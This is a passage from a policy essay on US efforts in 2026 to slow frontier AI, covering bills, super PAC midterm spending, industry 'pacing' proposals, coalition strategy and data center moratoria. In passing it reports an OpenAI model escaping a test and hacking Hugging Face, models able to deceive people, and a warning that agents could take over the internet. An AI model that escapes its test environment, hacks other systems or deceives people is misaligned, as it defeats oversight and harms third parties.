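The same senators soon found it much harder to pass legislation. In December 2025, after Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws, Edward Markey introduced a bill to protect states' power to regulate AI. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3557* (2025) lists 11 sponsors, all Democrats or independents who caucus with them, and no action after the bill went to committee. Despite the 2025 victory, state lawmakers were again afraid by June 2026 that Congress would override their AI laws, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another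 state AI law preemption* (2026).

### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, published their bill on September 23, 2026. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The bill would also require the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence.

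The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so its definition matters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives two tests, and a system that met either would be illegal. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

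The word "match" sets a much lower bar than the usual definition of superintelligence. The summary also doesn't specify which humans an AI would have to match. If the standard is average people, existing models may already qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might count as artificial general intelligence. Since the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, the definition could determine whether companies have to delete products that customers use today.

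The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. These abilities are easier to test for than superintelligence itself. But AI models can already deceive people sometimes, so regulators would need to decide how much deception would trigger the ban. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke enthusiastically about medical breakthroughs, but companies reading only the definitions might be less sure that the ban excludes medical AI.

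People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders's office compares with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which usually means being forced to dissolve. Such severe penalties would deter a company that knew it was about to break the law, but they might also make prosecutors and judges reluctant to apply the ban in doubtful cases.

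Some AI company employees endorsed the bill, but the Associated Press said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, in an article Fortune published as *"It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'"* (2026). Like all unfinished bills, it will expire when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will control the committees in the next Congress and can hold hearings if Sanders and Casar reintroduce the bill. It would still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature to become law.

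Many Democrats may not want a slowdown either. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, is starting a House caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides told Newsweek that doing nothing or banning AI was "a false choice." Moderates like him would probably be much more willing to vote for testing rules than for a pause.

### Two narrower bills

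In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety information and hire government-licensed auditors, who would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate and whether it followed them. The draft didn't force companies to obey the auditors, but an aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would.

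In exchange, the draft would override state laws on developing AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a trade. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to support a bill.

Safety advocates disagreed about whether to take the deal. Supporters argued that Washington needed to start building the staff and expertise to regulate AI, and that waiting for a friendlier Congress would waste time. Steinhauser's group and Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the draft. So did some industry and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. The midterms are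 over, but Democrats will now have a majority and less need to give up state laws in return for Republican votes.

Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a simpler bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July, after an OpenAI model escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order them to use it. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a powerful model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*.

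| | Sanders-Casar | Obernolte-Trahan draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop training | Yes, until rules exist; permanently for superintelligence | No | No |
| Control over models in use | Government approval before release | Regular outside audits | Emergency shutdown orders |
| Notable penalty | 20 years in prison | Not settled in the June draft | $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order |
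| Parties of the lead sponsors | Independent and Democratic | Republican and Democratic | Democratic and Republican |

The Kill Switch Act has supporters with opposite goals. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, a 2026 announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network called it "the braking system that lets American AI accelerate." Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed it as a step toward dealing with the risk of human extinction. Beall argues that companies with reliable controls will release products faster, so supporters of a slowdown should count his side as allies on this bill only.

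### What AI money bought in the midterms

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Its main rival, Public First, has substantial backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, though these can fall well short of a slowdown. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

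The largest fight took place in a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which the group disliked. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither group got much for its money.

After that primary, the networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's biggest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where its groups supported the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

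The table shows the larger amounts that AI groups spent in competitive races, as reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Some of the money went to candidates in primaries, but the last column gives the November result. The Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance wants stronger regulation.

| Race | Group and position | Spent | November result for that side |
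|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's groups, for the Republican | $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for the Republican | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | $810,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, against the Republican | $612,000 | Won |
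| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against the Republican | $600,000 | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for the Republican | $509,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for the Republican | $263,000 | Won |

The candidates' party explains these results better than AI policy does. Both efforts to defeat a Republican succeeded, and five of the six to elect one failed, regardless of which side of the AI debate paid for them. Democrats did well across the country, so most of these Republicans might have lost even if AI groups had spent nothing. To estimate the effect of this spending, we would have to compare them with Republicans in similar seats where AI groups didn't spend.

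Headlines about the technology industry's losses also combined AI and cryptocurrency spending. White counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races called by the morning after the election, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in one Ohio Senate race.

### How the two sides read the results

Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." It has an interest in saying so, since it wants candidates to stop fearing its rival, Leading the Future. But in October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, although OpenAI's president and his wife are among Leading the Future's largest donors.

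Super PACs can achieve a high win rate by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. The crypto network Fairshake told a newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. AI groups also won every race in which their candidate was safe. Supporting a safe incumbent can still be useful, because she may remember who donated when a bill reaches her committee. Leading the Future and Public First even planned to support the same candidate, Oklahoma Republican Kevin Hern.

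Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, thinks the donations will keep influencing Congress, which he wrote would never "bite the hand that feeds it." We can't tell from the elections whether he is right, because their results show only whether the money swayed voters. Its effect on legislators would appear later, in the bills they decline to sponsor.

Voters were much clearer about data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats win important races. Candidates who oppose a large AI project can evidently win, which should make legislators less afraid of the industry. But people who vote against a nearby data center don't necessarily support stopping the same company from training its next model in another state.

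AI was more visible than in earlier elections, and Sanders told CNN it had become "a major campaign issue all over the country." But the economy mattered more to voters, and few races offered a choice between a candidate who wanted to slow frontier AI and one who didn't. In the New York primary, both leading candidates campaigned on AI safety. In Michigan, Mallory McMorrow ran for the Senate with an unusually detailed AI agenda. Democrats nominated Abdul El-Sayed instead, but they had many reasons besides AI to prefer one to the other. A statewide ballot question on pausing frontier training would measure support for a slowdown much more directly than these races did.

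## Does support from AI companies and their staff help?

Four heads of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, publicly backed a slowdown in 2026, and more than a thousand employees signed a letter with a similar message. But while Altman was telling reporters that AI development needed to slow down, OpenAI's president was helping to fund candidates who favoured light regulation. Support from the companies and their staff makes the danger more believable. It is less useful for passing a strict law, because the companies have asked for much less than MIRI or Sanders and have given up little so far.

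### What insiders asked for in 2026

Anthropic had mostly backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53, but by June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to regulate frontier models more like aircraft. Under his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, outside testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic had a stake in those safeguards. That summer it had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune (2026).

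On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, 1,134 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They wrote that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

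The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By September, the letter's website listed 1,386 names. That is a lot given MIRI's estimate that the top AI companies employed only around 5,000 technical staff in 2025, although the companies have grown since and some signatories are not technical. The careful wording probably helped attract signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he thought survival depended on coordinating to slow down, while others may have wanted only the option to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the text, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

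Early in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities, arguing that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

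Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way.
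- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026) reports that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right" and made no commitment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also agreed in public. He had earlier suggested an international research centre modelled on the physics laboratory CERN and an inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, which would give governments a much larger role than Amodei's first step. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

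In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but supported stronger legislation than before. In June he had wanted officials to be able to block the release of dangerous models. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he now also wanted them to be able to block the *training* of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Officials could use this power to slow frontier development considerably, depending on where they set the thresholds.

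### Why their support could help

AI researchers who back a slowdown are persuasive, like hawks who vouch for arms treaties, because people expect them to oppose it. Their pay and shares depend on building the next model. When Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, writes that AI is advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for," a senator can't dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology.

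The industry is also less united than it was in 2024, when OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. When companies agree that a rule is unworkable, few legislators know enough to argue. Companies have a harder time making that case when a competitor has already said it can comply. Chipmakers and AI developers now have different interests too, because during a slowdown a developer might profit from selling its existing models for longer, while Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

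Employees can put pressure on their own companies because skilled researchers are hard to replace. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects some candidates name a safety practice to fit in.

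### What Anthropic's delay was worth

A company is more believable when it gives something up. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects including alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

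Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Amodei and the forecasters could both be right. Anthropic risked losing six weeks to its competitors, but its smaller experiments continued and those competitors kept training, so the field as a whole barely slowed. The delay is therefore much more useful as evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than as a safety measure.

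The announced delay is imperfect even as evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), citing Reuters. Investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but they evidently did not expect the delay to cost them much.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) attacks the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If AI needs six more generations of self-improvement to become extremely dangerous, as he supposes, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. These totals are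 upper limits, because older models could keep doing research during each wait.

People who want a full slowdown consider a delay of a year or two too short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. On this view, Amodei's support could do harm by persuading legislators that a short domestic delay is responsible and a pause is extreme.

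### Attacks from left and right

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, thinks Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that all three of Amodei's steps would benefit Anthropic, which could drop them when they became inconvenient. He doubts the evaluators most. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic staff they work beside earn, they will eventually apply to work there, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people invested in the company. Karpf says bank supervisors can resist this pressure because the law puts them in the banks and the government can impose huge fines.

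Amodei has since proposed requiring evaluators by law, which addresses the complaint about enforcement but leaves open who would pay them. A tax on frontier companies could fund government salaries, though the government would struggle to match AI companies' pay.

Conservatives doubt that AI companies need help to slow down. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," in a post quoted by the Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026). Sacks thinks they want an antitrust exemption so they can form a cartel, and government approvals that would protect them from lawsuits. He also says customers want reliable AI and courts punish dangerous products, so caution is just good business.

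That argument works for ordinary defects, but less well for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, since a court can't collect the rest. Sacks also doesn't address the competitive pressure that the employees described. But he is right that an agreement among the leading companies to hold back products could raise prices and protect their profits, whatever their motives.

The public is receptive to these attacks. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Most Americans also doubt that the government can regulate AI, so distrust of companies does not necessarily lead to support for a regulator. Amodei may be especially bad at persuading Republicans. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls him a "MAGA bogeyman." If Zaller is right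 about elite cues, Republicans who link a slowdown with Amodei may turn against it. A survey experiment could test this by telling a random half of respondents that Anthropic supports a bill.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle described the suspicion behind many of these attacks in a 1983 article. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. Yandle thought many regulations lasted because they had both kinds of supporter.

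The two groups want the same law but care about different parts of it. In the late 1970s, for instance, American regulators required new coal power plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists got a strict-sounding rule, and mining companies in the East, whose coal was high in sulphur, got protection from cleaner Western coal. Letting plants choose how to cut their emissions could have improved the air as much for less money.

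In AI policy, the scientists and pause campaigners are the Baptists. A leading company could profit from mandatory tests because it could easily pay their fixed cost, while a startup might not be able to. Trent (2026) wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat," meaning it would keep competitors out. Limits on the rate of progress could also preserve the current ranking of companies. Amodei supports denying advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's foreign rivals, though many people with no commercial interest support those controls on security grounds.

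A coalition with companies that stand to profit can still be worthwhile. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. The danger is that companies will shape the wording of the law in their own favor, because they have more lawyers than campaigners do and a stronger reason to read every clause. Plan A is harder to explain as a law that serves the leading companies, since it would make them publish their methods and so erode their advantage over competitors. A company that endorsed that provision would be giving up much more than one that endorsed testing.

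Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. These employees may sincerely fear AI and still prefer the version of a law that protects their savings.

### What the companies have done

Anthropic's draft legislation is a good test of its motives. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It was also weaker than the proposals Amodei made in June and six weeks after the leak.

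| | June essay | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | If outside tests show unacceptable risk | Only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Training or release, past certain thresholds |
| Who tests | A government agency, or private groups it authorises and inspects | Evaluators who need no license | Government agencies or groups they license |
| State AI laws | Not discussed | Overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

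Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The draft fits Karpf's prediction that the company would compromise its principles when writing them into legal text. Anthropic may instead have written a bill it thought a Republican Congress would pass, then asked for more once Democrats had won. The November essay also rejects any weakening of companies' liability for harm, although a bootlegger would be expected to want weaker liability. The text Anthropic's lobbyists support in the new Congress will be better evidence than either essay.

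OpenAI's record is mixed too. It paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, but on September 29 it launched products designed to make AI more independent. Basu also cites a New York Times report from that day that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacks.

That same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding." It sets out four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. The accord presumably required little of either Huang or Amodei, since both could sign it even though Huang opposed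 a slowdown and Amodei had just called for one.

Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start," while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. The accord is perhaps the most practical way that company support could hurt the case for a law, because a legislator who doesn't want to vote on a slowdown can now point to a promise that the industry and the president have already made.

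The companies' finances are making a slowdown more expensive for them. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," then raised $81 billion in its public offering in November. The new shareholders paid a price based on expectations of rapid growth, so they stand to lose money if a law holds back the next model. Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions," although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Going public may also make some employees more willing to criticise their employer or resign, because they have less to lose once they can sell their shares.

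## Should the coalition be built on catastrophe or on jobs, children and data centers?

AI companies have so far backed weaker laws than a slowdown would need, so supporters of a slowdown have to find most of their allies elsewhere. They could build a wide coalition of people who fear AI for different reasons, such as job loss, harm to children, higher power bills or losing control of superintelligence. Or they could build a narrow one that recruits only on catastrophic risk and relies more on experts than on mass support.

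### The case for a wide coalition

Between a few dozen and a couple hundred people protested against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The article also cites a 2025 Seismic poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

Supporters of a wide coalition think that people who fear extinction can't beat the industry alone. Alex McCoy, who works with left-wing groups for the advocacy organisation Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety would never match the industry's power "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together." McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI anyway, and thinks the groups that take part will shape the bill.

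John Sherman, a former television producer, mainly fears extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination." He imagines a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office and about a data center behind the local school, his teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and his daughter wants to leave college for a construction job. An organiser could talk to any of them without mentioning superintelligence. McCoy would then tell them that their problems all come from a few executives and investors whom nobody can hold to account.

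AI companies threaten a wide range of jobs because they are trying to build systems that can do nearly everything people do. A cap on capabilities meant to prevent catastrophe would therefore limit the threat to jobs too. It has much less to do with complaints about the noise of a data center.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* makes the more defensive argument that a movement against AI is forming whether safety advocates like it or not, so they should join early and try to steer it.

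### The case for staying narrow

The essay is a reply to Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI policy and doubts that safety advocates could steer the coalition much. Leicht (2026) argues in *Press Play To Continue* that nearly every other group in the coalition has more voters and stronger lobbyists, so negotiators would trade away the safety provisions. Congress might pass a domestic pause and leave the treaty for later, because politicians would want a victory before the next primaries. Leicht thinks this would be worse than no pause, since chips, money and researchers would move to countries where American voters have no say.

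A mass movement also finds it hard to change its demands. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that extinction risk can't be tracked this way, and the useful policies keep changing. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be demanding something unworkable. Leicht also worries that organised anger looks manufactured. Senators took the opposition to the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws seriously because it seemed spontaneous, and they might not have if wealthy funders had spent the previous year recruiting the opponents.

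In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht adds that once voters care about an AI issue, policy depends more on their general mood than on the merits. If unemployment rises for any reason, politicians will blame AI. He would rather safety advocates and companies compromise while few people are watching. He admits that this delays the public's say, but defends it by arguing that voters can judge the results later.

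A less drastic version limits the coalition's platform instead of its membership. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that advocates must fight over chips, licensing and treaties, but argues that every position they take on immigration or the Middle East makes them less credible to people who might agree with them about AI.

Much of this disagreement comes from wanting different laws. Leicht opposes a pause and proposes transparency rules, then outside audits, then "surgical" fixes for whatever problems the audits find. A narrow coalition may well be enough to pass these, as SB 53 suggests. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* asks what he would do if the audits showed that only a global pause was safe. Legislators would then need public support for a costly measure, and nobody would have built that support. But Leicht is right that a verified agreement needs precise drafting, which crowds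 are bad at. Advocates of a treaty would need experts to draft it as well as the votes to pass it.

### What allies might settle for

The partners in a wide coalition could get much of what they want while frontier training continues.

| Partner | Main complaint | What might satisfy them | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of data centers | Power bills, water, noise | Companies pay for the grid, or build elsewhere | Very small |
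| Parents | Chatbots that harm children | Age checks, limits on companion chatbots | Very small |
| Workers | Job loss | Benefits, retraining, limits on replacing staff | Small, unless sales fall sharply |
| Critics of corporate power | A few companies control AI | Taxes, public ownership, breaking up companies | Unclear; more competitors might speed it up |
| People who fear loss of control | Unsafe superintelligence | Enforced limits on training | Large |

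TIME reported that politicians in both parties, including Donald Trump, have called on companies to pay their "fair share" of utility costs. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend could accept such a bargain and lose very little time.

Some of these partners would also make the issue more partisan. Bernie Sanders's tax on AI companies' stock is a natural answer to job loss for a progressive, but a Republican who wants a slowdown would struggle to vote for a bill that contained it. Republicans have other reasons not to turn against AI. Doing so would split the party's populists from its technology donors, Leicht notes in *AI & Jobs*, and Republicans have been in power while AI spread. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, but a treaty would still need at least eleven Republican votes, so advocates must keep the issue from becoming a Democratic one. Child safety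 carries less of this risk, since conservatives such as Marsha Blackburn already campaign on it.

General hostility to AI can also make specific warnings less believable. Leicht observes that many of AI's critics think it is a scam, and people who believe that have no reason to fear superintelligence. A senator who hears one witness call chatbots useless and the next warn that their successors could overpower humanity might dismiss both. Exaggeration also hurts credibility. If a campaigner overstates how much water a data center uses and the company corrects the figure, its lobbyists will bring up the error when the same coalition warns about loss of control.

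### What a narrow coalition lacks

A narrow coalition can keep its claims accurate and its demands precise, but politicians have little to fear from it. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though prominent scientists backed it and a friendly poll found 70 percent support. Leicht thinks expert credibility and vague public approval are the movement's best assets, but they seem to work best for laws that companies can tolerate.

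Without many members, a movement also depends on a few donors. The Future of Life Institute organised the main joint efforts against superintelligence. Most of its wealth came from a single cryptocurrency gift in 2021, worth about $665 million, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Another large source of money for AI safety, the FTX Future Fund, vanished within days when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. Opponents such as Marc Andreessen attack these funders as "unaccountable dark money." Andreessen is a large political donor himself, but a group with thousands of paying members can answer the charge more easily.

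### The data center moratorium

A ban on new data centers is the wide coalition's most successful demand. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want a national ban, and some people who fear extinction would accept one as a way to slow AI. Most local campaigners have more immediate reasons. In Memphis, Black-led groups fought pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces much of the current opposition to those groups. An organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centers came up almost every time he knocked on doors.

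| Place | What happened in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a national moratorium in March | Not passed |
| Maine | Legislature voted to ban data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Vetoed in April |
| New York | Governor Kathy Hochul paused permits for data centers above 50 megawatts for up to a year | In force from July |
| Communities in ten states | Voters decided 41 local measures in November | All but one went against data centers |

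Maine shows how one project can stop a statewide moratorium. The House passed the bill 79 to 62 and the Senate 21 to 13 (JURIST, 2026, *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US*). Governor Janet Mills broadly supported a moratorium (Mak and Jones, 2026, *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill*), but she vetoed this one because it did not exempt a data center planned for Jay, a town that had lost its mill. The House then voted 72 to 65 to override her, about 20 votes short of the required two-thirds (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*).

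New York's legislature passed its own one-year moratorium in June, but Governor Hochul's office said the bill needed more work, and she signed an executive order instead, citing utility bills and natural resources. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that the order halted $10 billion of development. But New York had not been a destination for the biggest data centers, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), so the order probably had little effect on frontier developers.

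In the November measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data center development, and citizens had started more than half of the measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. The votes were mainly in small and rural communities, according to Industrial Info Resources' *Data Center Ballot Measures Pass by Wide Margins in Dozens of Communities*, so they are weaker evidence of how cities would vote.

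A company that can't build a data center in one town can usually build it in another. As a made-up example, suppose the computing power available for frontier AI doubles every year, and a state that was going to host 3 percent of it bans new data centers. If none of that capacity moved elsewhere, companies would reach any given total about 16 days late. If 90 percent of it moved promptly, they would be less than two days late.

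A national ban would matter far more. It would delay the growth of computing power by a full year if that growth stopped for a year, and by about five months if half of the planned growth went ahead in other countries. AI capabilities would be delayed less, because researchers would keep improving their methods and companies could move chips from serving customers to training. A moratorium might therefore affect customers before it affected frontier research.

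The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would ban exports of advanced American AI chips to any country without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment, in order to stop companies from moving abroad. A reader commenting on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* cited this clause as evidence that a populist bill can include export controls. Leicht thinks the clause is inadequate, because supply chains would migrate over time and other countries could pool the chips they already have. He also doubts it would survive negotiations, since people angry about power bills don't need it.

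Opponents of the bill agree that a national ban would slow AI. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Chris Koopman and Kevin Frazier write that the ban would let politicians decide who gets scarce computing power, without buying time for safety. That is a fair criticism of a moratorium without safety research. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders sympathize with local campaigns, but argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) that the focus on buildings distracts people from the power of the companies that own them.

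The organising in these fights is probably their main value to a slowdown campaign. It has produced experienced volunteers, but hardly anyone has asked them to work for a cap on training.

### Do different fears compete?

If people can worry about only so much, a coalition that talks about jobs might reduce concern about extinction. The best evidence comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). Participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which was much higher to begin with. With that many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large drop in concern about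 present harms.

This is a good answer to critics who say extinction campaigners distract people from present harms. It is weaker evidence on whether talk of jobs distracts people from extinction, though it counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. The issues are more likely to compete for attention in Congress, where committees have limited time and a member who has passed a child safety bill can tell voters that she has dealt with AI.

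Changing people's opinions may not get them to act, either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* describes an experiment in several countries that exposed people to competing political narratives about AI's economic effects. The narratives shifted policy preferences in the expected directions but made people less willing to take political action and reduced support for the most extreme petitions. Organisers may therefore be wrong to expect fear of job loss to bring people out to protest. Data center campaigns may avoid the problem because they give people a specific building to stop and a local vote on it.

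### What protest can achieve

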